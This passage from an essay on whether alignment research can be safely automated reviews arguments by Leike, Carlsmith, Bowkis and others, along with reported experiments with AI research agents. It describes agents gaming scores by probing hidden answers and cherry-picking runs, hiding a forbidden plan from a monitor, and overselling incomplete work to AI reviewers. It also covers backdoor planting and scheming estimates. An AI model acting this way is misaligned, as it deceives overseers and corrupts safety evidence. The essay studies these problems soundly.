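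Jan Leike made an influential case for the plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), while working on alignment at OpenAI. He argues that people only need to build a model that does alignment research better than they can and then check its work, rather than work out how to control an AI far smarter than themselves. This saves time only if alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike thinks it is, and repeated the claim in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

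Leike's evidence from academic research comes from the NeurIPS conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12, yet different committees judging the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both would reject the same ones. He also reports 94% agreement on accepting the highest-rated papers, which is stronger evidence, but two committees can both accept a paper that is wrong.

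Leike also considers what would happen if nobody could evaluate alignment research. A person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so every AI company would have to solve it separately. This would be as much a problem for human research as for AI research. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who distrusts only the AI's work, but it doesn't make the research any easier to evaluate.

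Leike allows for exceptions. A malicious model could plant a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, they may find it easier to rewrite it than to find a hidden flaw. If a model relies on an intuition and can offer no evidence for it, Leike would throw the result away even though it might be right, and Klowden and Tao agree with him on this.

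### When experts disagree and feedback comes late

Leike acknowledges that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan asked him how a model could learn to choose research directions. Leike answered that people can reward the model before a project finishes, by judging whether a direction looks better than any they would have thought of. This makes the feedback faster, but the model learns from experts' first impressions on questions where experts disagree.

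Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this into a full objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, people deploy the next generation, which then joins the research. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could go badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

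People can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see what it does. They test weaker models or use artificial scenarios instead, and someone has to judge how much the results reveal about how a powerful model would act in a real situation.

Someone also has to combine many results whose errors may be linked. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start at 50:50, and ten papers each find evidence that is three times as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance that the model is scheming is about 5%, roughly 3,000 times the first estimate, even if every paper followed its method perfectly.

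Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the errors people don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" when the model being tested can see the name.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the decades before it was corrected. But if an estimate of a model's safety is too optimistic, people may find out only after they have deployed the model.

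#### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), replies that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. Sometimes people only have to see whether a number went up. They can judge what Carlsmith calls normal science using experiments and proofs. For conceptual research, which resembles philosophy or futurism, they have to rely on "just thinking about it", and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

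Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments to test whether models that are honest when people can check them stay honest when people can't. People could then judge a piece of conceptual research partly by the process that produced it.

Checkable and uncheckable work overlap. A reader in the online discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour requires researchers to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did. Carlsmith's order of work is still sensible because it uses AI first where its mistakes are easiest to find, but it only reduces uncheckable judgement and does not remove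 it.

Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, concedes in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that its researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing their scalable oversight work on them for much of 2025. He thinks automation can go ahead anyway, because decisions that depend on research taste take up very little of researchers' time. But a quick decision can still matter a great deal, since a team can choose the wrong question in an afternoon and spend a year on it. To make up for models' poor taste, Leike suggests letting them try many ideas, keeping the most interesting results and having models replicate those results repeatedly. Replication catches results that were due to luck but, as one reader replied, it does much less to catch errors of judgement that closely related models share.

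### What automated researchers have done so far

According to Leike, Claude took over almost all the code writing for alignment research at Anthropic during 2025, and most of the reading of transcripts. The company's main measure of progress is also automated. One model puts another in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A third model grades the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. He expects the work to get harder once models act in ways people can't follow, because researchers would then be improving a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

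In 2026, Anthropic reported two experiments in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could reach by training on correct answers, then scored each method by the share of that gap it closed. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

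Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

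The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers therefore recommend using entirely new data to test any method the agents find.

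Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built more of these precautions into the second experiment. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception and flattery, in the following way:

1. An agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change the explanation to fit them.
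2. A monitoring model compared the code with the paper and rejected methods that broke the rules.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.
4. The researchers tried the leading methods on a test the agents had never seen, on larger models and in open-ended audits.

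The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure, and the gains carried over to the hidden tests. These methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

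Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. This is a small version of Leike's plan to have one model help align its successor.

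These experiments support Leike's argument for research that ends in a score. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because a test could show whether a fix worked. Another version of their paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which makes this limit clearer. Someone still has to judge whether the tests measure what matters, and there is no test for a new kind of failure.

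### Correct proofs that explain little

Even in mathematics, a formal verifier checks only part of what people want from a proof. Klowden and Tao describe "odorless" proofs, which pass verification but give readers little insight. A good human proof usually comes with an account of why the argument works, what prompted it and where else it might apply. Training a model only to pass verification does not reward it for supplying any of this. For example, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with verified proofs that contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

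A result can also be correct, new and worthless. A computer could prove that 8,051 × 8,053 = 64,834,703, and then prove a million similar facts that nobody has written down before. Klowden and Tao worry about a flood of AI-generated papers with less obvious examples, theorems that are true but connect to nothing else. When a proof took months, mathematicians mostly worked on problems their colleagues cared about, so the effort filtered out many worthless results. That filter disappears when proofs take little effort, and no verifier replaces it by checking whether a theorem is worth proving.

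Nobody can check a theorem's value the way a verifier checks its proof, but people can test whether the proof has taught them anything. A few specialists could attempt one related problem before reading the proof and another afterwards. If they do no better on the second, the theorem may still be useful as a fact, but a journal has less reason to give the proof 30 pages.

### Options for an answer nobody can check

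Someone with an AI's answer to a question like the charity's can do four things with it, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Option | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the answer | People can manage without it, and delay costs little | Events force a decision before people reach their own |
| Treat it as a suggestion that a person must rebuild | The person would notice if the argument didn't work | The person follows the AI's reasoning and repeats its mistake |
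| Score the AI on similar questions with known answers | Skill on those questions carries over to this one | The known questions are easier or differ in a way nobody noticed |
| Wait for the outcome | It will come in time, and a wrong answer will do limited harm | The harm comes first, or nobody can tell what caused the outcome |

Rebuilding works best if the person puts the AI's answer away and writes out the argument from the original sources. If they get stuck, they have found a step the AI may have made look easier than it is. This takes much longer than reading the answer, so it makes sense only for the few suggestions that would change a decision.

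Bowkis and colleagues suggest scoring models on research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The model gets the early notes and has to continue the work, and people compare its conclusions with the known result. The test needs plenty of questions, because if 20 models with no skill each answer ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a two in three chance that at least one gets eight or more right. Even after a long record of success, nobody can measure whether a model's skill carries over to a task on which people can't recognise success.

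Which option is best depends on the work:

- For a strategy, the charity's trustees could ask for the best case on each side, rebuild the one that persuades them, and begin with spending they can stop.
- For a forecast about 2050, they could ask what the same reasoning predicts for next year and trust it less if that turns out wrong.
- A new concept needs no verdict at first. Researchers can try it out and keep it if it helps them solve problems whose answers they can check.
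- For theoretical safety research, people can have a verifier check the mathematical parts and rebuild the rest. They shouldn't deploy a powerful model on the strength of an argument that only an AI has followed.

### The cost of leaving good work unused

Leike warns that people who distrust all alignment research produced by AI may miss a big opportunity for progress. Suppose nine in ten of an AI's uncheckable suggestions are right, and each right one saves a team a month. If each wrong one sets the team back six months, following them all saves an average of 0.3 months per suggestion. If each wrong one sets the team back two years, following them all loses an average of 1.5 months per suggestion. Refusing every suggestion would waste useful work when mistakes cause only short delays.

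Klowden and Tao object to trusting AI with structural tasks, meaning those that other work will rest on. Their wording therefore allows a team to follow an unverified hunch from an AI for a week, as long as the team doesn't build on it. The defence of limiting AI to checkable work is stronger when mistakes are serious, because the calculation in favour of using unchecked output depends on knowing that the AI is right nine times in ten, and nobody knows how often it is right about work that can't be checked.

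Carlsmith raises a more serious problem. People may run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety research waits for people to check it. Refusing AI's help would then be dangerous too. Using AI for safety research that can be checked is part of the answer, but Carlsmith also thinks developers must be willing to slow down. If they aren't, limiting AI to checkable work in safety research alone could leave that research further behind.

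### Rivals who don't follow the rule

Klowden and Tao acknowledge that a careful user of AI may fall behind "less scrupulous rivals" in the short term. That user may also face criticism from colleagues who reject AI altogether. Careless rivals may face consequences for their errors later, but only if somebody finds the errors. If the work can't be checked, that may never happen, so competition can reward carelessness for a long time.

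Leike argues that it is acceptable for an automated alignment researcher to be less efficient, because it doesn't have to compete in a market as a chatbot does. But the company that runs it does have to compete, and may want to use the same computers for its next product.

AI output would be no more reliable if everyone broke the rule. But the pressure means people can't be expected to follow the rule when others don't and doing so would greatly harm their own prospects. Funders, journals and governments can change the incentives, for instance by asking every applicant how they checked their AI-assisted work. In the discussion of his essay, Carlsmith says he is very worried about the least cautious developers pushing ahead, and expects norms and laws to play an important role in restraining them.

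### When AI reviews better than people do

The rule relies on people as checkers, yet King and Worthington found that AI reviews of draft papers were better than those of well-paid experts. If an AI reviews work better than the available human referee, it seems odd to accept work on the referee's approval but not on the AI's.

A more useful review doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Where an AI critic beats human reviewers at finding planted errors, people have good reason to give its findings more weight. But they can't run that test on a fifty-year strategy, because while they could plant a false statistic in it, they couldn't plant a misjudgement that everyone would agree was a mistake.

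The objection still exposes a weakness in the rule. People can easily mistake an expert's reading of a piece of work for verification, even on questions where expert judgement is unreliable. The rule would be better if it counted a person or program as a checker only for the kinds of error they have been shown to catch. A human committee might then not qualify on some questions, and its plans on those questions would deserve the same caution as an AI's.

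### AI checking AI

If people need an AI critic to check an AI generator, they may need another AI to check the critic, and so on. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes failures of AI review, based mainly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long and difficult tasks. The models often oversold incomplete work, and their write-ups sometimes convinced an AI reviewer that they had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. A run that cheated could look better to the reviewer than one that didn't, even though it had achieved less.

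Klowden and Tao describe a case in which nobody cheated. Tao helped start an effort to have AI tools search for existing work on open mathematical problems and to post summaries on a website. In later searches, the tools began to rely on those summaries as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything the first search had missed.

Some precautions follow from Greenblatt's account. The person, not the generator, should write the reviewer's instructions, because models that write them sometimes ask for a gentle review. The person should also give the reviewer the work itself, a warning not to trust the generator's description of it, and a list of the kinds of cheating to look for. Greenblatt thought the problem was about 70% likely to diminish greatly within a year on tasks like his, but very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than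 doing the work.

The regress can end with something other than another AI's opinion. In mathematics it can end with a verifier's kernel, and in the experiments at Anthropic it ended with a test the agents had never seen. A debate can end with a question small enough for a person to answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a hard judgement helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they expect experts to keep disagreeing about some parts. The charity's question has several such parts, such as how much the trustees should value people who will live fifty years from now. The trustees would still have to answer that themselves after another round of AI review.
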